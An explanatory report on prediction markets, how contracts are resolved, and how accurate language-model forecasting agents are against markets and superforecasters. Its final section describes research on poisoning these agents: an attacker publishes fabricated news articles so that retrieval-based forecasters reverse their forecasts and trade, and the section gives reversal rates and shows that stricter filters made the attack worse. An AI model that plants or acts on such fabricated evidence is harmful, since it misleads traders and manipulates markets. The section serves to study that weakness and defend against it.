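# AI agents as traders and resolvers in prediction markets

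## How a prediction market works and where software agents take part

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The contracts cover subjects such as elections, interest rates, football matches and the weather. The best-known venues are Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs one market on a blockchain (a public ledger shared by many computers) and a separate exchange for US customers. The software agents discussed here are mostly programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can forecast the events, trade on the forecasts and help decide what happened.

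Trading on Kalshi and the two Polymarket venues totaled $19.46 billion in one week in late September 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026). Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, puts Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion, including some $68 billion in trades involving parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all come true. Sports and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, and finance and economics together less than 1%, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays a report in Fortune. Those shares count contracts at notional value, so a contract bought for 5 cents counts as much as one bought for 95.

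### The contract and its price

US regulators call the contracts traded on prediction markets "event contracts". A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet, whereas on an exchange the traders set the price through competing bids and offers. The CFTC bases its legal position on that difference, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”*. On 9 October 2026, after federal appeals courts disagreed about sports contracts, the CFTC proposed to define event contracts expressly as swaps, a class of derivative under its jurisdiction.

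Suppose a platform lists the contract "Will the regulator approve drug X by 30 June?" and Yes trades at 40 cents. A buyer who pays a price p and puts the chance of approval at q expects to gain q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. Someone who puts the chance at 55% therefore expects to make 15 cents per contract and has a reason to buy. Someone who puts it at 30% has a reason to sell or, equivalently, to buy No at 60 cents. Buying pushes the price up, selling pushes it down, and news moves it because traders revise their beliefs. For this reason, practitioners often read the price as an implied probability, as Kota (2026) notes in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, so they would read 40 cents as a 40% chance of approval.

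Market prices have a decent record as forecasts. Kota cites research on five US presidential elections in which prices came closer to the result than polls 74% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the markets, because a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, while a price reflects bets on the outcome.

Still, a price balances the money bet on each side, so it reflects average opinion only indirectly. If all traders size their bets by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of their wealth, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q wants w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, where a negative number means No contracts. Purchases then match sales only when p equals the average belief weighted by wealth. For example, if one trader has $9,000 and puts the probability at 35%, and another has $1,000 and puts it at 85%, the price is 40 cents. If the second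 trader had another $1,000, the price would rise to 44 cents without any news about the drug.

Waiting for a contract to settle also costs money, because Kalshi's customers must put up their full possible loss in advance. At 4% interest, a dollar guaranteed in a year is worth about 96 cents today. Unless the platform pays interest on the collateral, a long-dated contract on a near-certain outcome can trade below its probability, and nobody gains by correcting the price. UA.News reports that, according to the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz, some of Kalshi's institutional traders exploit retail customers' mistakes, including their tendency to overestimate the chance of unlikely outcomes. If professionals don't trade enough to offset that tendency, a contract priced at 3 cents may have well under a 3% chance of paying out.

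The price tracks the chance that the contract will pay, which can differ from the chance that the event will happen. This is the most important gap for anyone who wants to automate any part of the process. Whether the contract pays depends on how somebody applies written rules. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market that stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace.

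### Drug X from listing to the deadline

Under the resolution criteria, the written rules that come with the listing, the contract resolves to Yes if the regulator's public register shows a marketing approval for drug X dated 30 June or earlier, and otherwise to No. Nobody considered whether to count conditional approvals, which let a company sell a drug while it finishes its trials.

In March, Ana buys 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents and Ben takes the other side, buying 100 No contracts at 60 cents. She pays $40, he pays $60, and the platform holds the $100 that one of them will receive. Ana could have accepted whatever price was on offer (a market order) or named the highest price she would pay and risked not trading at all (a limit order). She can also sell before the regulator decides, like the trader in Built In's guide to Kalshi who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 before the event. When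 an expert panel backs drug X in May and the price reaches 60 cents, Ana can sell her contracts for a $20 profit.

She holds on. On 28 June the regulator grants a conditional approval, and Yes jumps to 85 cents. It does not go to 99, because some traders have now read the rules closely. What happens next depends on who the resolver is, that is, on the person, committee, vote or program that decides how the contract pays out. (Blockchain writers call the resolver an oracle.)

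### Settlement by the exchange: Kalshi

Kalshi determines the outcomes of its own markets. Each contract's terms set the rules and the data source. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says the determination can take from one hour to more than twelve hours after the market closes, depending mostly on when the source delivers the data. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* lists typical sources: the leagues and large news organisations for sport, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Federal Reserve for economics, and the National Weather Service for weather. Kalshi files these sources with the CFTC as part of the contract terms.

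For drug X, a member of Kalshi's markets team would check the register. The market may stay open in the meantime. Kalshi tells its customers that a market can still be open after the event has happened, because the company often has to wait for the official publication. The conditional approval would probably go to the Outcome Review Committee, which, according to Kota, handles ambiguous cases. *How Markets Are Settled*, a help page from Underdog, which offers Kalshi's markets to its customers, says that the committee settles markets in general. Once there is a decision, Kalshi pays one dollar per winning contract, on net positions only, according to its *Market Settlement*.

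This is quick, and there is a regulated company to complain to. But it depends on a single firm's judgment, and Kota doubts that the approach scales to many thousands of simultaneous markets. Polymarket's US exchange works similarly. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*, Polymarket's own Markets Team checks the criteria and resolves the markets there.

### Settlement by challenge and vote: UMA

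Polymarket's blockchain market relies on UMA, a protocol with its own tradable token. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed outcome unless someone stakes money to dispute it. Polymarket's documentation, as of late November 2026, describes the steps.

A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. Anyone who disagrees can dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. The first dispute opens a new round of proposals, and a second sends the question to a vote of UMA token holders, after 24 to 48 hours in which both sides can submit evidence on UMA's Discord channels. The vote takes about 48 more hours, so the whole process takes four to six days. Voters commit to their answers before anyone reveals them, and those who vote for the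 wrong outcome lose part of their stake, as Kota describes.

In the Drug X market, a proposer might put forward Yes on 29 June, and a holder of No contracts might dispute it within the two-hour window. If the second proposal is also disputed, the token holders debate whether a conditional approval counts as an approval. If they decide on Yes, Ana redeems her 100 contracts for $100, making a profit of $60, and Ben's contracts are worthless.

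The bond deters guessing. A proposer who loses the bond B when wrong and earns a reward r when right profits on average only if the chance of being right exceeds B/(B + r). With a $750 bond and an assumed reward of $5, the threshold is 99.3%. This calculation excludes any contracts the proposer holds in the same market, which can be worth far more than $750.

Disputes are rare. Kota puts them at about 1.5% of UMA proposals. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 retrieved from Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4%, though that total includes markets still open, many of which nobody had yet had reason to dispute. Even so, the disputed events accounted for about $972 million in trading.

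Most Polymarket markets accept proposals only from a whitelist of addresses, as Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* explains, although Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires a record of accurate proposals, with at least five proposals in the past six months. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) counted 177 whitelisted addresses in November 2025 and reported that incorrect proposals had fallen by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. This is UMA's own before-and-after comparison over a short period, but the direction is plausible because the restriction was aimed at premature and careless proposals. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

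In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the new contract that links UMA to Polymarket. The audit listed the contract's trusted operators, including a permissioned resolver who must act before any outcome becomes final. It also noted that the code does not limit how long a market can stay unresolved. After a first dispute, the original request still goes to the token holders, but their answer does not affect the market, which uses the result of the replacement round.

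Some contracts don't need this process because a program can settle them by arithmetic. For markets on whether bitcoin rises within a given hour, for example, Polymarket compares two time-weighted average prices from the data provider Chainlink, and the same observations always give the same result. Deciding whether a conditional approval counts as an approval, however, requires interpretation. Polymarket's next version includes a component that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for new markets to start using that version.

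### The roles open to an agent

An agent here is a program that searches, decides and acts without a person approving each step. It can take part in the drug X contract at six stages.

| Role | Task in the drug X market | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Estimates the chance of approval before the deadline | Whoever trades on the estimate |
| Trader | Buys or sells when estimate and price differ | The trader |
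| Market maker | Offers to buy at 39 cents and sell at 41, and lives off the gap | The market maker, to better-informed traders |
| Proposer | Puts forward Yes or No as the outcome | The proposer, through the bond |
| Disputer | Challenges a proposal it considers wrong | The disputer, through the counter-bond |
| Resolver | Decides how the contract pays out | Mostly the traders on the wrong side |

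Software already fills several of these roles. UMA publishes instructions for "programmatic proposers and disputers", including the addresses they need to monitor. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* assumes that a significant share of the whitelisted addresses are bots, many of them proposing uncontroversial results such as sports scores. This is an informed guess, because the addresses are anonymous. A bot can copy a final score from a data feed without a language model. Language models are more relevant to tasks that require reading, such as following the news before a market's deadline and applying its rules afterward.

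### Forecasting is not resolving

Before 30 June, the question about drug X has no answer. A forecaster can use any relevant information, including how often this regulator approves similar drugs, a rumour from the trial, and the market price. The forecaster should give a probability, and 40% can be an excellent forecast whether or not the regulator approves the drug.

The resolver takes the same question after the fact and checks the record against the written criteria, a task Kota likens to fact verification. It should not use much of what helps a forecaster. A resolver that consulted the market price would be letting the traders settle their own bet, and a rumour of approval doesn't count if the rules name the register as the source. The resolver can't answer "probably", but it can sometimes answer "too early to say". The answer can also be unclear even when the facts are not. Wen and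 colleagues describe a market on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit, where everyone could see the jacket but it was unclear whether it counted as a suit.

Language models can do well at resolving disputes and still be poor at predicting them. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute, and the best was right 57% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. When a dispute was already under way and the models could search the web, the better ones agreed with UMA's final decision in nearly nine cases out of ten. Agreeing with UMA is not quite the same as being right, and a resolver that is right nine times out of ten still sends one payout in ten to the wrong people.

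The share of correct decisions is a sensible first measure of a resolver. A forecaster's probabilities need a finer measure, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A 40% forecast that drug X will be approved scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it is approved and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it is not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected score q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² is lowest when the forecast f equals q, so forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious score worse on average.

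Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: about 40% of the things a forecaster puts at 40% should come true. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose four of ten drugs are approved. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. A second forecaster says 80% for five of the drugs, including all four that are approved, and 0% for the rest. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.08 because they separate the likely approvals from the unlikely ones. A third forecaster picks out the same five drugs but says 90% for them and 10% for the rest. These forecasts are overconfident about the first group and too cautious about the second,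 yet they score 0.09, far better than the first forecaster's.

Market prices can also be given Brier scores, so they are the natural benchmark for a forecasting agent. The comparison is fair only if the agent's forecasts and the prices cover the same questions at the same time. A forecast for drug X made on 28 June should beat a price from March because it can draw on newer information.

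## How reliable language-model forecasters are

On several public tests, the best forecasting agents now do about as well as skilled human forecasters. Beating the market price is harder, and most agents fail even when they can see the price. Some published scores also overstate accuracy because the agents had access to information from after the forecast date.

### From question to probability

A retrieval-augmented forecaster searches for news, gives it to a language model and returns a probability. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three of them with small open models, following a design that is common in research. If someone asked about drug X, the simplest of them would go through six steps:

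1. It writes five search queries, such as "drug X advisory panel", and adds the question itself as a sixth.
2. It converts the queries and a news archive into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the 20 closest articles from the previous 60 days.
3. It rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and keeps up to ten that score at least 4.
4. It summarises those articles in bullet points.
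5. It reasons through the question five times and gives a probability each time. The answers differ because language models choose their words partly at random.
6. It reports the median of the five.

The prompt for step 5 often contains forecasting advice. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes the prompt it gives its own bots. Metaculus tells the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. For drug X, the outcome if nothing changes is no approval. Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

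Every step can lose or distort information. If the model rates an article about the expert panel's vote at 3, the forecast won't take the vote into account. News can also make forecasts less accurate. On 500 questions, the Brier score of one of Lu and Zhang's models worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it, no better than answering 50% every time. Its average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. This is probably because journalists write about things that might happen and rarely report that nothing did. A more cautious prompt and a stricter relevance filter improved the score to 0.184, but always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. These are small models, though, much weaker than those behind the leading systems.

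### Ten agents and a supervisor, or eight forecasts and an average

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which ten agents research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its own search queries, basing each new one on earlier results. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, this adaptive search scored 0.114, compared with 0.117 for a fixed set of three queries to the same search provider and 0.123 for no search.

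The system must then combine ten probabilities into one, and taking the mean works well. If several forecasts of an event have mean m and the outcome is o, their average Brier score equals (m − o)², which is the mean's own score, plus the variance of the forecasts. The mean therefore scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, and the gain grows with their disagreement. For example, if an event happens, forecasts of 30% and 70% score 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140.

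Asking another language model to read the ten forecasts and choose a final number did worse than the mean (0.1168), because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The AIA supervisor instead looks for points the agents disagree on, such as how often a regulator approves similar drugs, and runs its own searches to settle them. It replaces the mean only when it reports high confidence in its revision. This method scored 0.1125.

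A final correction, Platt scaling, moves forecasts away from 50%. It multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant, here √3, so that 60% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 98%. This makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%, but overall the scaling helped more than the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 for both the scaled mean and the complete system, so it isn't clear that the supervisor adds anything once the forecasts have been scaled.

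xAI's Grok forecasting system has a simple design. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI gave the model the question, web search, search on X and a tool for running Python code, then generated eight forecasts and averaged them. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which reconstructs the system, notes that it has no supervisor or calibration step. The startup Cassi built a more elaborate system that uses sub-questions, several models and another model to review the reasoning. The two systems tied for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, behind the human benchmark, so a good score did not require an elaborate design.

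Search habits may matter more. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots in its tournaments used an average of 1.7 distinct research sources, while the other bots used 1.0. No search provider was consistently better than the rest. The link between using more sources and winning is only a correlation, and people who connect a second source probably also take more care with the rest of their bot.

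### The record against skilled people

ForecastBench tests forecasters on events that haven't happened yet and scores the answers later. Each round has 500 questions, half from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus ("market questions") and half generated from databases of share prices, economic statistics and similar series ("dataset questions"). For the human benchmark, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered one round in July 2024.

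In January 2026 the superforecasters led language models by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues projected that the models would catch up in November, give or take about a year. They may have caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions.

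"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The data did not contradict the test's starting assumption of equal accuracy, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and around 0.15 for the others, but they also could not rule out a modest human lead. According to Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard, the superforecasters still ranked first overall that month.

The people and the programs also answered different questions, two years apart. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the market price's squared error from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 on 57 resolved questions from 2024, and Cassi's entry beat it by 0.0220 on newer ones. The comparison is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat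 in both periods, which nobody has established.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers can now prepare for the dataset questions because the sources are public. These criticisms are fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

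Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters more directly. From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The bots did not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. The bot team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means it gave the actual outcomes about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20, or about 18% less probability.

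That is a large improvement in less than a year. The bots did worse in the individual comparison, where nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, although Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous. Teams of two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone, but adding dozens of weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. AIs also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the scoring favored those who were closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can update every forecast every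 day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

ForecastBench's market questions come with a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who simply copied this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, which runs up to 100 and gives 50 for always answering 50%. The median score of ForecastBench's own test models was lower, at 68.1 with the price in their prompt and 51.5 without it.

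Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so they can arguably be tested without the correction, and both were then significantly more accurate than the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

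Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster with and without the market price, and on questions from more active markets. The table shows their results beside those of Lu and Zhang's best system with news.

| Question set | Questions | Forecaster's Brier score | Market price's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA, ForecastBench market questions, price shown | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| AIA, same questions, price hidden | 76 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
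| AIA, actively traded markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| AIA, live markets, August 2025, price hidden | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| Lu and Zhang, small open model | 500 | 0.184 | 0.074 |

The third row deserves the most weight because it covers markets in politics, economics and technology that attracted real trading, and on those markets the price was more accurate than the forecaster. Its 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. The live test is the most trustworthy in design because nobody knew the outcomes, but its 64 markets are too few to establish which of the two scores is better. Without search, the same system scored 0.361 on those 64 markets, much worse than answering 50% every time.

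A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful. On the actively traded markets, a mix of two-thirds price and one-third AIA forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the forecasts contained some information that traders had missed. However, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a forecaster that is more accurate than the market can lose money with a poor betting strategy.

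Easy questions also make forecasters look more accurate. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where almost any sensible forecaster does well. If a share b of events happens, a forecaster who always answers b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.127 for Lu and Zhang's questions, where 15% of events happened, and 0.24 where 40% happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolved No, which would give 0.19. A score of 0.15 would therefore be poor on Lu and Zhang's questions but good on a set where 40% of events happen, so scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

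### Overconfidence and inconsistent answers

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, 40% of which resolved yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40%, and only by about 6%. The study also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, which ranged from 0.12 for the best model to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 in its most intensive reasoning mode. In that mode, GPT-5.2 produced 26 times as much text as Claude but had a Brier score of about 0.43, evidently because its reasoning led to confident answers that were often wrong.

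This seems to contradict Alur and colleagues, who found that language models are too cautious and that pushing their forecasts away from 50% helps. The findings probably differ because KalshiBench tests individual models, whereas the AIA correction applies to the mean of ten forecasts by agents that have searched the news. Averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle, because each agent has found only part of the evidence and a few outliers can lower a well-founded forecast of 95%. Cassi makes no such correction and says its forecasts are already well calibrated. A correction factor that suits one system may make another's forecasts worse, so developers need to check it whenever they change the model.

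Consistency tests compare a forecaster's answers to related questions, whereas calibration tests treat each question separately. Consistency tests also don't require anyone to know the outcomes. For example, the probabilities of approval and no approval must add up to 100%, and the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. An approval by 30 June is also an approval by 30 September, so approval by the later date can't be less likely.

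Breaking these rules costs a trader money. Suppose an agent puts the chance of drug X being approved at 45% by June and 40% by September, and trades at those prices. Someone can buy No for June at 55 cents and Yes for September at 40 cents. At least one of the two contracts will pay a dollar whatever the regulator does, so the buyer makes at least 5 cents.

Market prices set a demanding standard of consistency for language-model forecasters. Fan and colleagues recorded daily prices for groups of Polymarket contracts that differed only in their deadlines. A contract with a later deadline should not be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline, and it was more than two cents cheaper in only 0.6% of the daily records for each group. Language models have more trouble keeping deadlines in order because the same model can give different answers to an identical question. When Lu and Zhang ran one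 of their forecasters twice, the two answers differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of the forecasts switched to the other side of 50%. If that forecaster priced two deadlines in separate runs and their true probabilities were three points apart, it would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. Averaging more runs or asking about all the deadlines together would reduce these errors.

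Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025 on conditional questions, such as how likely a drug is to be approved if the expert panel votes against it. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts quoted in the article expect gradual improvement but still rate the models below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

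### Forecasts that include the future

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if it didn't know the outcome. Backtests only work if the model has no information from after the forecast date.

The first is the training data. Suppose a model's training data runs to September and a researcher asks it to forecast the drug X decision as of 1 May. An August article on the drug's first sales would reveal the outcome, even if the data didn't include the decision itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how documents from between the forecast date and the end of the training period carry traces of the outcome. Using only questions that resolve after the training data ends avoids the problem, but every new model then needs new questions.

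The second is search. Google and other search engines can restrict results to pages from before a given date, but later information still gets through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes four ways this happens. Publishers update a page without changing its date. An old article appears beside links to today's headlines. An omission can also be a clue, for example when a list of the year's approvals doesn't mention the drug. Some pages carry the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that today's search engines may rank old articles using later knowledge of what turned out to matter, which a filter that checks each page for later information can't correct.

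Leaked information can improve a forecaster's score greatly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The study's forecaster scored 0.24 with leak-free documents, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.10 with documents that leaked strongly. A score of 0.10 would look like superforecaster performance, although the study's questions differ from ForecastBench's.

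Most of the AIA results are backtests, but leakage probably explains little of the system's performance. Alur and colleagues estimate that only 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Their agents read many results per question, however, and if leaks were independent, 60 results would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The language model the researchers used to detect leaks also missed 9 of the 25 in a sample they checked by hand. Still, removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score by only 0.0002, and the system also did well in a live test, where leakage was impossible. That test covered only 64 markets, which is too few to settle the matter.

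Some backtests have better safeguards against leaks of later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines the search engine's date filter with a language model that checks each page's content, a date limit on other tools and a block on websites that announce the outcomes. Lu and Zhang searched a stored archive and dated each article by when a crawler collected it, because the dates that publishers declared ranged from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 articles they retrieved postdated the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the individual claims in a forecast's reasoning and has the model rewrite the forecast without those that depend on later information. The resulting loss of accuracy varied by task and gives some idea of how much of each original score came from leaks. Results on live questions are still better evidence than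 backtests, and a backtest that doesn't describe its safeguards deserves little trust.

### Subjects and time horizons

Language models forecast best when the work is collecting data and calculating how often something has happened before. In ForecastBench's preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions by July 2026. In the Metaculus tournament, the bot team also did better than the professionals on numerical questions (a score of 3.47), but worse on Yes/No (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Metaculus warns that the samples for all three question types are small.

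The programs also read more than any person could. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. But such agents can fail on web pages that people open easily, especially those that rely on JavaScript. If the drug regulator's register is one of these pages, an agent might have to infer the approval from news reports, which may not say whether it was conditional.

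One-off events are harder for everyone to forecast. One day before the first reports, Polymarket prices were on the right side of 50% for all 51 central-bank decisions that Fan and colleagues examined, but for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes. These figures describe traders, not language models, but a forecaster that relies on the market price will share the traders' errors, and one that relies on published news has little to go on before the first report.

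The evidence also covers only short periods. The live markets in the AIA test closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, and the Metaculus Cup runs for four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes human judgment still has an advantage in forecasts over several years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

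## What fabricated news does to a forecasting system

A forecasting agent that searches the news may read material published by people who have bet on the outcome. Some of it may be poisoned evidence, which is false or altered material that someone publishes so that an automated system will read it and change its answer. For example, someone who holds No contracts on the approval of drug X could publish an invented report that the regulator has found a safety problem. An agent that reads the report might cut its probability of approval from 60% to 20% and sell Yes contracts, which would move the price in the publisher's favor.

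In experiments, reading a single invented article was usually enough to make a model reverse a forecast that the article contradicted. When the forecasting systems ran their own searches, the reversal rate was about 10 to 70 percentage points above normal, depending on the system and the subject.

### An attacker who can only publish

Lu and Zhang studied the same weak attacker as Zhang and Stadie, who worked independently. The attacker knows the forecasting question and wants to move the answer in a particular direction, but can't see or change the model, its search queries or the retriever (the software that picks the articles the model reads). The attacker can only publish articles and wait for the system to find them, and doesn't find out whether the attack worked.

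Fabricated news is easy to publish because, as Zhang and Stadie point out, commercial news indexes carry paid press-release wires and little-known outlets alongside the major publishers. Fabrications sent through ordinary channels have moved prices before. Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, rose about 30% in 2021 after a fake press release about a partnership with Walmart, and Avon's shares rose 20% in 2015 after someone filed a false takeover offer with the US securities regulator. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe a larger case from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Unlike the publish-only attacker, those hackers controlled a trusted account.

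The attack works only if the system retrieves the article and the model then follows it. Exposure is the share of runs in which the article reaches the model. The reversal rate is the share of forecasts that opposed the attacker's direction before the attack and switched to the attacker's side afterward. For a Yes/No question, the two sides are above and below 50%, so the measure is rather coarse. It counts a fall from 51% to 49% as a reversal but not a fall from 95% to 55%.

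Some forecasts reverse even without an attack, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the model reads the fabricated article in a fraction e of cases, and its forecasts reverse at rate r when it reads the article and b when it doesn't, the overall reversal rate is er + (1 − e)b. With e = 20%, r = 80% and b = 5%, an attack could have a headline rate of 80% but an overall rate of 20%, and 5 points of that 20% would have occurred without the attack.

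### Small models and 17 million articles

Lu and Zhang used an archive of 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each of 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, they had a language model write false news articles and added these to the archive. They then ran their three small-model forecasters and compared the answers with those from the clean archive.

In the simplest forecaster, one planted article arguing for Yes reversed 56% of the forecasts that were initially below 50%. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. The forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles, so search gave little protection.

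Only part of this effect came from the false claims. As a placebo, Lu and Zhang added five articles on the same topic that gave equal weight to both outcomes, and these moved 30% of the forecasts from below 50% to above it. The slant of the five false articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 points. The study has no single-article placebo, so the same calculation isn't possible for the 56% figure. Subtracting the five-article placebo from that figure leaves 26 points, and subtracting only the 12% of forecasts that changed sides in a plain re-run leaves 44. The effect of one article's slant is probably between 26 and 44 points.

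The publisher's name made almost no difference to the models' forecasts, though a human reader would usually give more weight to a news agency than to an unknown website. When Lu and Zhang attributed identical articles to major news agencies, the average forecast rose by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for obscure websites and 21.4 for the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

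Stricter filtering made the attack more effective. The more cautious forecaster kept at most five articles, each rated at least 5 out of 6 for relevance by the model, and its prompt told the model to be skeptical of reports from a single source. After subtracting the placebo effect, five false articles raised its forecasts by 22 points, compared with 18 for the forecaster with the looser filter. This happened because the model gave the false articles an average relevance rating of 5.8 and the genuine ones only 3.4, so the stricter filter removed mostly genuine news. It kept an average of 3.7 false articles among up to five, while the looser filter kept 4.1 among up to ten.

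One of the questions was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The forecaster put the chance at 15% with the clean archive and at 95% after reading five false articles. Tether did not become insolvent, so the forecaster's Brier score on this question (lower is better) rose from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 0.95² = 0.9025. The market price at the time was 9 cents, which scores 0.0081.

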